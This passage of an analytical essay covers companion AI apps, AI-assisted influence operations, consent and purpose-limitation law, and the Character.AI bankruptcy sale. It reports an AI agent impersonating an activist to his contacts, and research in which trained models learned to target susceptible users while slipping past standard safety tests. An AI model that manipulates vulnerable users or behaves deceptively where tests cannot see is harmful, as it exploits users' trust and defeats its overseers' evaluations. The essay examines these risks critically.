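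GoLaxy's documents show that there is a market for psychological profiles of named people, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that the company had companion data. Such a company would learn far more about Dana from her companion chats than from her public posts. That danger comes from the chat records, not from any model trained on them.

### How far influence campaigns reach

Most of what the public knows about AI in influence operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish regular reports on accounts they have banned or groups they have tracked. Even the early cases were varied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten, including a scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines and covert campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. Also in 2025, Anthropic found a commercial influence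 service that used Claude to make some of the operation's decisions as well as write its content.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in tasks such as researching and deceiving targets. By May, the group was writing of "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

Producing more content has not reliably brought more readers. Anthropic's September 2026 report rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity confined to a single platform) to six (operations that prompt a policy response or call for violence).

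| Operation | What it produced or ran | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaign in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets made to look spontaneous | 1 |
| French advertising agency with clients of varying politics | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
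| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station | 4 |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations that reached the most real people supplied state media, which already had audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on social media. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the difference seemed to depend mainly on how popular the posting account was.

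This is the second objection to premise 4, that reaching people is harder than persuading them. *Puppets or partners?*, a 2026 paper on campaigns that have real people post AI-written messages, makes the same point about costs: *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that the text is almost free, while recruiting the people to post it remains expensive. A campaign's effect is roughly a product:

$$\text{people persuaded} = \text{people reached} \times \text{share who engage} \times \text{share of those persuaded}$$

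In the British experiments, a reward model made the Llama models' conversations about a third more persuasive, which would raise the last factor by the same proportion. The first factor can differ by hundreds or thousands of times between two posts from the same batch, so an operator would usually do better to spend money on distribution. Some fraudsters already seem to do this. In a scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a Cambodian network bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men, which led them to a flirtatious chatbot and then to human scammers. OpenAI considers the advertisements a key reason the scam attracted people. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

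A few operations have tried something closer to companionship. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer who was criticising the United States. In a more intrusive case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent clone an activist's Telegram account and impersonate him. The agent copied his style from about 8,400 of his posts and talked politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. According to Anthropic, the group also used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran.

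The operators had private conversations, profiles and the trust of people who thought they were talking to someone they knew. Of the cases in these reports, this one comes closest to what critics of companion training fear, and it used a general-purpose model and one man's contacts. Anthropic rated the operation two on the Breakout Scale. That scale is badly suited to operations that work through private messages because it measures how far content spreads, so a campaign that changed the minds of thirty well-chosen people could score very low.

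None of the operations in these published accounts is known to have used companion data or a companion-trained model. But such use could have gone unnoticed, because AI companies see only what people do with their own models. OpenAI learned about a large Chinese operation, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, because one participant used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The operation also ran models on its own computers, where OpenAI could not see them. A group with a stolen companion model would probably run it that way too. Anthropic also says it sometimes bans operators before they have time to build an audience, which makes influence campaigns look less successful than they might have been.

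### An app that already has an audience

A companion app avoids the problem of reach, since its users open it by choice and expect to be talked to. If an app had a million users and its owner could persuade one in 200 of them to do something, that would be 5,000 people. The best-documented post from one of the Russian state-media operations in Anthropic's report had about 2,000 views, so it would have persuaded fewer people even if it had convinced every reader.

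*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner and hears the name of a restaurant that paid for the mention. It then extends the example to a user who asks the partner about a political debate. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) develops this into a general account of conversational AI. The dilemma arises when people trust an AI system that seems supportive but serves goals that conflict with their own. Erickson lists four kinds of harm: covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging people's behaviour, and surveillance. This is a conceptual argument, not evidence that companion apps do these things, but it explains why trust matters so much, since people are less suspicious of a friend's recommendation than of a stranger's advertisement.

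Some fraudsters have built their own apps instead of taking over an existing one. Anthropic's report mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users, and the Date Bait scammers sent men to a fake dating platform. The users thought they were meeting people, so these are not companion apps in the usual sense. But they show that running the app is a practical way to commit fraud, and that the operator doesn't need to steal data that users will supply themselves.

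An existing audience also has drawbacks for a manipulator. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users over time, so an owner might have only weeks to influence a user. People who come for romantic roleplay may not welcome political opinions from their companion. Users can also take screenshots, so an app that urged millions of them to support the same candidate would soon be in the news. Covert advertising would be easier to hide, because companions recommend films and restaurants anyway. Influence aimed only at susceptible users, the kind that Williams and colleagues' models learned, would also be easier to hide, because an ordinary tester would see nothing wrong.

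Whether users' trust in a companion app makes them easier to persuade is untested. If it does, the app's owner could benefit from that trust even with an ordinary model licensed from someone else, one that hasn't learned a general skill at persuasion from users' conversations.

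## What a companion user consents to

Premise 5 is that current law and technical tools do not stop companies from building a general skill and using it for other purposes. Consent is the most familiar legal safeguard, but it may not protect Dana, who told her companion that she gives in when someone threatens to leave. She may never have agreed to let the company train on that message. Even if she did, it isn't clear that her agreement could cover what the model learned.

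### Training by default

Most large developers train on users' chats without asking first. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 policy documents from six US companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on chats by default. Anthropic had used only the chats of people who opted in, but it switched to an opt-out in September 2025. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying the company might use people's interactions to improve its AI models.

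OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out of training, while Meta described no clear one. Only Microsoft said that it removed names, phone numbers and sensitive details from chats before training. The companies generally left business customers' data out of training unless those customers opted in. These policies matter here because many people use general-purpose chatbots as companions, even though none of the six companies is a dedicated companion company.

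US law mostly allows this. California's privacy act, which King and colleagues consider the broadest in the country, doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data. It gives people rights over data a company already has, such as the right to delete it or limit the use of sensitive details. State laws written for companions do little about training. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the two best-known, which regulate how the companion behaves and don't require consent for training. New York requires companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and California adds reminders for minors to take breaks and safeguards against sexual content.

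In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven companies' companion chatbots. The inquiry focused on harm to children, but the FTC also asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The answers could reveal a good deal about training, but the inquiry is only a request for information and doesn't restrict what the companies do.

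### Europe's conditions for consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. For consent to be valid, a person must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information, and through an unambiguous statement or action. Companies need *explicit* consent to process sensitive data, such as information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, unless another exception applies. People can withdraw their consent at any time, and the company must make this as easy as giving it.

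The requirement of an unambiguous action is the simplest to apply. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so Dana hasn't consented to training if the setting was already on when she opened her account. Companies usually don't claim she has. Consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data, and every developer in King and colleagues' sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on *legitimate interests* instead. This basis allows a company to use data it needs for a lawful aim, unless people's rights outweigh that aim. Dana can object, but the company doesn't have to ask her first.

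Legitimate interests aren't enough for sensitive data, so a company that trains on users' accounts of illness or sex will usually need their explicit consent or have to remove those passages. But the sensitive categories don't match what a manipulator would find useful. If Dana mentioned that she had hay fever, that would be health data, but her remark about yielding to threats might receive only ordinary protection, because it isn't a diagnosis and may not reveal anything about her sex life.

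Consent isn't free if refusing means losing something the user shouldn't have to give up. An app that made Dana choose between letting it train on her chats and losing a companion she had talked to for a year would probably fail this test, since it doesn't need to train on her chats to answer them. If she can switch training off and keep the companion unchanged, her attachment alone doesn't make her consent invalid. People often make serious decisions about those they love, and the law doesn't treat them as incapable of doing so.

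King and colleagues criticise OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting for making people feel guilty about refusing. Dana would find the same request harder to refuse if it came from a chatbot she regards as her partner, especially if it told her that training would help it understand her. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, some people reassured a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes. A company that wanted users to consent freely would ask them on an ordinary settings screen, without involving the character.

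Because consent must be for a specific purpose, the company should ask about training separately from providing the chat, and about advertising separately from both. "To improve our services" is too vague. The company could easily be more precise and say, for example, that it uses replies to train a model that predicts what keeps people talking. That would be much more useful to Dana than a long explanation of language models.

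Informing users properly is more difficult. King and colleagues had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and they doubt that users understand what they are agreeing to. Clearer writing would solve part of the problem, but a company can't tell Dana everything its model will learn, because it doesn't know. When Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' ratings, the models learned to single out susceptible users, and standard safety tests barely detected this. A company whose model had learned this by accident couldn't have warned anyone.

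Withdrawing consent is similarly limited, because under the GDPR it doesn't make earlier processing unlawful if the company had valid consent at the time. Dana can withdraw consent to keep her messages out of the next round of training, but this doesn't automatically undo training already done.

### The case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, applied some of these rules to Replika, a companion app made by the US company Luka. On 2 February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. That June, the Garante suspended the order on condition that Luka make several changes, including adding an age check and showing users an updated privacy policy.

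*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, also gives Luka's account of how it developed its model. The company used people's reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", and their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad. It added small pieces of the conversations to show what people were reacting to. Luka said it removed names and other identifiers from these pieces and shuffled them so that nobody could link them to a particular user.

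This is almost exactly the material a reward model needs. Luka said it used the data to evaluate its model, find patterns and build filters against inappropriate content, and the decision doesn't suggest that it trained Replika to hold people's attention. Still, its account shows that a company can protect Dana's secret by removing everything that identifies her, yet keep the data it needs to learn how people like her react.

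It may not even fully protect the secret. King and colleagues describe an investigation in which reporters identified at least one person from chats that contractors had reviewed for Meta. The details in a conversation can reveal who someone is, even without a name.

Luka argued that users shared sensitive data spontaneously, and that this amounted to explicit consent. The argument has some force for the conversation itself, because someone who tells a companion about her depression presumably wants it to take that into account. It is much weaker for training, which she hasn't mentioned. The Garante didn't rule on the argument. It had cited the GDPR's article on sensitive data in its emergency order, but left that article out of its later charges.

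The final decision found three sets of violations, all as of 2 February 2023.

| GDPR articles | What Luka had done wrong |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) and 6, on lawful processing | It hadn't identified a legal basis for each use of data, including the development of its language model. |
| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13, on transparency | Its privacy policy was only in English, didn't separate chatting from model development, and didn't say how long the company kept data. |
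| 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), on collecting no more data than necessary and designing a service to protect it | It had no age check, so it could collect data from the minors it claimed to exclude. |

The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in its press release *AI* on 19 May 2025. Luka had not answered the formal charges. By the time of the fine, Luka had rewritten its privacy policy to give a legal basis for each use of data, and the Garante required no further change on that point. But it ordered Luka to fix the remaining problems with the policy and the age check. Users could get round the age check by browsing in incognito mode and entering a different email address.

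The Garante found that Luka broke the law by failing to identify a legal basis, but it didn't rule out that a valid one could exist. Luka had submitted an assessment that named legitimate interests as the basis for developing its model. The Garante objected that the document was undated and didn't work through the required test of whether the interest is legitimate, whether the processing is necessary and whether people's rights outweigh that interest. It left open whether companion training could pass that test, pending a separate inquiry in which it has asked Luka what kinds of data it trains on, how it assesses the risks and whether it anonymises the data. It doesn't appear to have announced a result.

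An appeal is pending, according to the Garante's notes on the fine, and its prospects are uncertain. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which had also concerned the legal basis for training. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

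Luka has also disputed the Garante's jurisdiction, claiming to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante rejected this because Luka provided no evidence, not even the name of the Dutch company. OpenAI, by contrast, had set up an Irish company in February 2024, so OpenAI's victory may not help Luka much.

Regulators can change what companies do even without a fine that holds up in court. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI let users opt out of training. This made refusing easier, but OpenAI still didn't have to ask users first.

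### Children and people who never used the app

Under the GDPR, a parent must give or authorise consent to an online service for a child under 16, though countries can lower that age to as little as 13. The Garante initially accused Luka of breaking the rules on children's consent but dropped that charge. It reasoned that because Luka didn't offer Replika to minors, the company didn't need a legal basis for processing that wasn't supposed to happen. Yet until February 2023, any child could have registered. A company that formally excludes children can therefore avoid the rules on their consent, although it can still be held responsible for failing to keep them out.

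The large developers had different policies for teenagers. Microsoft told users that it didn't train on the chats of signed-in people under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't describe any separate treatment, so King and colleagues concluded that they probably trained on older children's chats by default. Anthropic barred under-18s but didn't verify users' ages when they opened an account.

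Parental consent is an awkward solution for companion apps because the child may be talking about the parent. To give informed consent to training, a parent would need some idea of what the conversations contain, but reading them could destroy the privacy that made the child willing to talk. Geopolitechs raises a similar problem with deletion. A parent could demand that the company erase a 16-year-old's whole history with a companion they have confided in for years.

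The people users talk about have even less say. Users often ask a companion for advice about a partner, relative or friend, and usually have to describe that person. Replika's 2022 privacy policy had a section called "People mentioned in the chat". If Dana writes that her boyfriend has a drinking problem, she has disclosed information about his health. Her consent can't replace his, and he probably doesn't know she mentioned him.

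The GDPR generally requires companies to tell people when they get personal data about them from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Companion companies could often argue that the exception applies, since Dana may have given only her boyfriend's first name. Removing that name before training would lower the risk to him, but the model could still learn how Dana responded to advice about him, which might be more useful than his name.

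### China's separate consent rule

China's companion rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, Article 16 bars providers from training on sensitive personal information from users' interactions without *separate consent*, unless another law or administrative regulation allows it. Separate consent means that the user agrees to one named use, apart from accepting the general terms. Providers also need users' explicit consent to share interaction data with third parties, unless the law provides otherwise, and must let users copy and delete their chat histories.

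The December 2025 draft went much further, requiring separate consent for training on any user interaction data, sensitive or not. According to Geopolitechs, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China trained on users' data by default and let them opt out. Geopolitechs predicted that the draft rule would make such data almost impossible for companies to obtain. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version as generally easier for industry to comply with.

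When a model learns a general skill, this change may matter more than anything else in the rules. Chai trained its reward model on whether users wrote back, which isn't sensitive information in itself. The draft would have required a companion company to get separate consent to use those reactions, but the final version apparently lets it remove passages about illness, religion and the like, then train on the rest. The resulting model could still be good at keeping people talking.

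China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive information by the harm a leak or misuse could cause, including harm to a person's dignity, and its list of examples isn't exhaustive. Dana's fear of abandonment might therefore be more likely to count as sensitive in China than in Europe. The same law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a company needs a guardian's separate consent to train on any of it. For everyone else, software would have to pick out the sensitive messages from millions of others, and it could easily miss a disclosure that is sensitive only in context.

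Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the largest fine under the companion rules is only 200,000 yuan. However, these fines apply only when other laws don't already provide a penalty. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations, which a large company would take more seriously. The companion rules are less than five months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly regulators will enforce them.

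### Consenting to a secret and consenting to a skill

Suppose a company asks Dana for consent on a separate screen, explains the training in plain language, and lets her refuse without losing anything. She agrees. She can judge the risk to her secret fairly well, because she knows what she wrote, who might use it against her, and how much that would hurt.

Dana can't judge the skill in the same way, because neither she nor the company can predict what the model will learn from her messages, and most of the people it might influence are strangers to her. Suppose a fraudster later gets hold of the model and uses it on Tom, a widower who has never opened a companion app. Dana could give up some of her own privacy, but she had no authority to accept that risk for Tom. Nobody could have asked for his consent, because he had no connection with the company when it trained the model.

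Her refusal wouldn't have protected him either. Chai gained about 11 percentage points in conversation length from each tenfold increase in the number of training examples. If that pattern held, and if the people who refused were a random selection of users, losing a share *f* of the data would reduce the gain by

$$\text{loss} = 11 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

The company would lose about 3.3 points if half of users refused and 11 if 90% did. If Dana had contributed 1,000 of Chai's 24 million examples, the company would have lost about 0.0002 points by removing them. Real refusals wouldn't be random, and a company might lose more if its loneliest users were the ones who opted out. A rule that made most users refuse could weaken the skill, but each user has almost no control over whether it exists.

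The best reply is that this argument expects too much of consent. A patient who lets medical students watch an examination helps train doctors who will treat thousands of strangers. Some of those doctors may be negligent or even fraudulent, but we don't usually think this invalidates the patient's consent. The patient agrees to give up some privacy, and other rules protect the doctors' future patients. The GDPR accepts fairly broad consent for scientific research, because researchers often can't say at the start exactly how they will use the data.

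On this view, Dana needs to understand only what happens to her own words. Laws against fraud and manipulation should protect Tom, wherever the model got its skill. A ban on training could also hurt him, since a model that had learned from companion users might be better at comforting a widower.

The reply is convincing about Dana, whose consent can be valid without protecting anyone else, but less convincing about Tom. Medical students must pass exams and get a licence, and the GDPR allows broad consent for research only if the research follows recognised ethical standards. No comparable check applies before someone reuses a companion company's reward model for another purpose, and Europe's ban on manipulative AI covers only seriously harmful uses. Any protection for Tom has to come from limits on what companies may do with the data and the model, whatever Dana has agreed to.

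Asking her would still be worthwhile. She can care about what the company rewards the model for without understanding the model's weights. She might gladly help train a companion that comforts people but refuse to help train one that keeps them from logging off.

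## Purpose limitation and the sale of Character.AI

Whatever Dana agrees to, European law also restricts what a company may do with her messages later. Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, a company may not collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. This rule seems to protect Tom better than consent does, because it doesn't depend on how Dana answers a question on a settings screen. But it covers only personal data, and what a model has learned from millions of people may not count as that. A similar problem has now reached an American bankruptcy court, where Character.AI wants to sell its users' chats together with its AI models.

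### The compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. A new purpose can still be lawful if the person consents to it or a specific law authorises it. Otherwise the company has to work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider:

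- (a) any link between the two purposes;
- (b) the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- (c) the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive;
- (d) the possible consequences for the people the data describe;
- (e) safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The list isn't exhaustive and the factors have no fixed weights, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about the same app. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in 2022, in a case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, which had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes. It thought there was such a link between serving customers and finding and correcting errors in their database.

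A company can avoid the test by naming the later use when it first collects the data. It would then need only a legal basis for that use, the requirement Luka had trouble with. But the company has to be specific. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities said that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" were usually too vague.

Suppose Dana's app collected her chats only to talk with her, and the company later thinks of three other uses for them.

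| Factor | Improving the companion | Targeting advertisements at her | Training a general persuasion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Link | Close, if training fixes faults in the chat she uses | Weak, since advertising may pay for the chat but isn't part of it | Weak, since the model will talk to other people about other things |
| (b) Context | She might well expect it | She confided in a companion, not a salesman | She would hardly expect it |
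| (c) Nature of the data | Often sensitive | Often sensitive | Often sensitive |
| (d) Consequences for her | Usually small | Direct, since the company acts on what she confided | Almost none |
| (e) Safeguards | The company can remove her name | Limited, since the company must know whom to target | The company can remove her name |

Improving the companion is probably compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but "improving" can mean many things. Teaching a chatbot to stop contradicting itself is close to what Digi did with its database. Training a reward model to keep Dana typing is much further from what Digi did, and the consequences for her are worse if it succeeds. A regulator would have to ask what the company rewarded, which companies seldom disclose in their privacy policies.

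Advertising is the easiest of the three to judge. The 2013 guidance said that companies would almost always need opt-in consent for behavioural advertising. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about Meta that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise advertisements without their consent. The argument is stronger for a companion, because people tell it more.

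The first three factors count against the persuasion model, and I expect most regulators would decide on those alone. Oddly, the last two are more favourable to it than to advertising.

Training barely affects Dana, and the company can remove her name first. Factor (d) concerns the people whose data the company uses, and Tom isn't one of them. The test therefore has no clear place for the harm that critics of companion training fear most.

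The company might also argue that training a model is a statistical use of the data. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards, and fitting a model to millions of conversations is statistical in the everyday sense. But under Recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, nobody may use the results to support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person", whether or not that person's data went into them. This condition helps Tom, because using the model to choose what to tell him arguably breaches it. However, recitals aren't binding on their own, and the company would reply that choosing a sentence is hardly a "measure".

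Meta has already put the second use into practice. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Users could adjust their advertising preferences but couldn't opt out of the change. Meta said it wouldn't target advertisements using conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation, politics and a few similar subjects. It left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the launch.

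The excluded subjects closely follow the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so they wouldn't cover a woman's remark to Meta's chatbot that she can't face another weekend alone. Meta left out Europe, which suggests that privacy law restrains this kind of advertising, although EU competition rules on combining data from different services may also have contributed.

This kind of advertising depends on a user profile. Meta has to know which user mentioned hiking, so the data remain personal and purpose limitation applies at every step. But a company can use a general skill its model learned from conversations without linking it to any particular user.

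### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The company processed Dana's personal data during training, but if nobody can extract any information about her from the model, the GDPR may not regulate the model itself. Purpose limitation would then apply to the training, but not to a later sale of the model to an advertiser.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. It rejected the argument that a model is always anonymous because its weights are only numbers. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that queries would produce such data, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider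 all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

How hard someone tries therefore matters. If each query has a probability *p* of producing Dana's sentence along with her name, and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* queries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Someone who sends a million queries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is one in a million, and a 0.1% chance if *p* is one in a billion. If a million queries are cheap, a regulator should accept only the second value of *p*, even though a developer could describe either as tiny.

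A chatbot is more likely to fail this test than a reward model, because it produces text that may include memorised sentences. A reward model like Chai's produces only a score. An attacker might infer from an unusual score that a conversation was in the training data, but only if they already had the conversation. The reward model, which increased persuasion most in the British experiments, is therefore also the component a regulator is most likely to consider anonymous.

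The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, a company that acquires it should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, even though the training was unlawful. So a company could in principle train a persuasion model on Dana's chats for an incompatible purpose, accept a fine, and keep using the model.

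Regulators can prevent this by acting against the training. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, points out that the EDPB lists deletion of the model among the possible remedies. But a regulator would first have to find out about the training and then decide that deletion was proportionate. The EDPB also left Article 6(4) outside the Opinion's scope, so the Opinion doesn't settle whether training is compatible with the original purpose of providing a chat.

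When someone uses the model on Tom, his own messages are personal data, so the GDPR applies again to them. An advertiser would need a legal basis for processing them, but a romance scammer would ignore that requirement.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would probably widen this gap. Under its proposed definition, information about a person wouldn't count as personal data for a company that had no realistic way to identify them, even if another company could. A buyer of companion chats without names might then argue that purpose limitation doesn't apply to it, though people can often be identified from the details of long intimate conversations. The package would also confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if removing it took disproportionate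 effort.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The GDPR's existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree to these changes.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers who described manipulation as hidden influence, offers a different way to judge such uses. In her 2004 theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. It is proper for a patient to tell a doctor about a diagnosis in confidence, but if the doctor sells that information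 to an employer, both the recipient and the terms have changed.

This theory is hard to apply to companions because their norms are unsettled. If Dana's companion is like a friend, she can expect discretion, and advertising based on her fears is a betrayal, but if it is like an online game, she might expect the company to study how she plays. Nissenbaum allows new practices to break old norms if they serve people's interests and the setting's aims at least as well. A companion that learned from users to notice distress might pass that test, but one that learned from them how to sell insurance would not, because that has nothing to do with why people confide.

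This explains the difference between the three uses better than the five legal factors do. But it is still a theory about information flows, and a fraudster who uses the model on Tom learns nothing about Dana. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum came closer to the problem in 2014, when they described a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people's willingness to disclose things about themselves lets a company draw conclusions about everyone who resembles them. They were writing about predictions from large datasets, but Tom's position is much the same. His privacy isn't really at stake until the model starts talking to him, and protecting him requires a rule about what people may do with the model.

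### American deception law

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation. Many states' newer privacy laws contain a version of it, but the permitted purposes are largely those the company has disclosed, so a broad privacy policy can allow many uses. Enforcement therefore relies mostly on laws against deception. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

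This law can restrict a change of purpose if the company promised something else. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had told customers it wouldn't share their information but then changed its policy and rented the information out. In 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms so they could train on data they already held.

Kentucky has made a similar accusation against Character.AI. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* quotes the state's complaint, which accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model and of concealing how it used children's data. The quoted allegation depends on what the company had told people, not on what the model learned.

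The American approach is weak when a company is open about its plans. A company that announced from the start that it would train persuasion models on chats and license them to anyone would have deceived nobody. The approach has an advantage when a company did lie, because it then doesn't matter whether the company's model still contains personal data. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models because of such deception, which avoids the difficulty that anonymous models create in Europe.

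A companion can also make its own promises about privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission." It also called itself "a safe, confidential space". Jones describes another chatbot, posing as a therapist, that promised to keep everything between itself and the user. A reasonable person could take these answers seriously, because a question about where their data go isn't obviously part of the story, though the company can argue that users know its characters are fictional.

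### From Google's licence to bankruptcy

Google had already hired Character.AI's two founders and taken a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology in August 2024. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) puts the fee at $2.7 billion. A licence like this can pass on what a model has learned from users without transferring any conversations, and Dana and regulators might not find out what it covered.

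The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Families had sued over harm to their children, including suicides.

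On 13 October, Character.AI signed an agreement with Disney, which offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology, along with certain legal claims. The licence excludes users' data and chats, but it may still cover what the company learned from them, depending on what the licensed technology contains.

Character.AI needed another buyer for everything else, including the app and the chats. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company wanted to sell its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which can free a buyer from many of the seller's debts and legal claims.

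Section 363(b)(1) contains a special rule for personal information. Congress added it after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried in 2000 to sell customer records it had promised never to share. (A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 for the records' destruction.) The rule applies if the company's privacy policy on the day it filed for bankruptcy prohibited transfers of personally identifiable information to unaffiliated companies. The company may then sell the information only if one of two conditions holds:

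- the sale is consistent with the policy;
- an ombudsman has joined the case, and after a hearing the court approves the sale without anyone having shown that it would violate other laws.

Character.AI's policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company argued that the policy therefore already permitted the sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The two passages can be read together as a promise not to trade in data, with an exception for selling the company, though many users would probably have remembered only the promise.

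Section 363(b)(1) refers only to the policy in effect on the filing date, so someone who confided in a character in 2024 might have to rely on deception law to enforce what the company told her then. Smalley reports that Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to show what it had promised users in earlier versions and how it had told them about the changes.

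Like the GDPR, the bankruptcy rule would seldom cover a model's weights. It defines personally identifiable information as names, home and email addresses, phone numbers and other details that would allow someone to identify or contact a person. Even a company whose policy banned every transfer of personal information could therefore probably sell a reward model trained on that information.

### The ombudsman and the states

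The ombudsman advises the court on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy. A recent precedent is the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, in which the ombudsman produced a report of more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). The buyer, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, agreed to follow the company's existing privacy policies.

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The states kept pressing for one, and on 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, less than three weeks before the hearing on the sale. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general welcomed this as an independent check on the sale. Thomson's role extends beyond the chats, since *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on a press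 release from North Carolina's attorney general, lists "AI-related assets" among the things whose sale she is to review.

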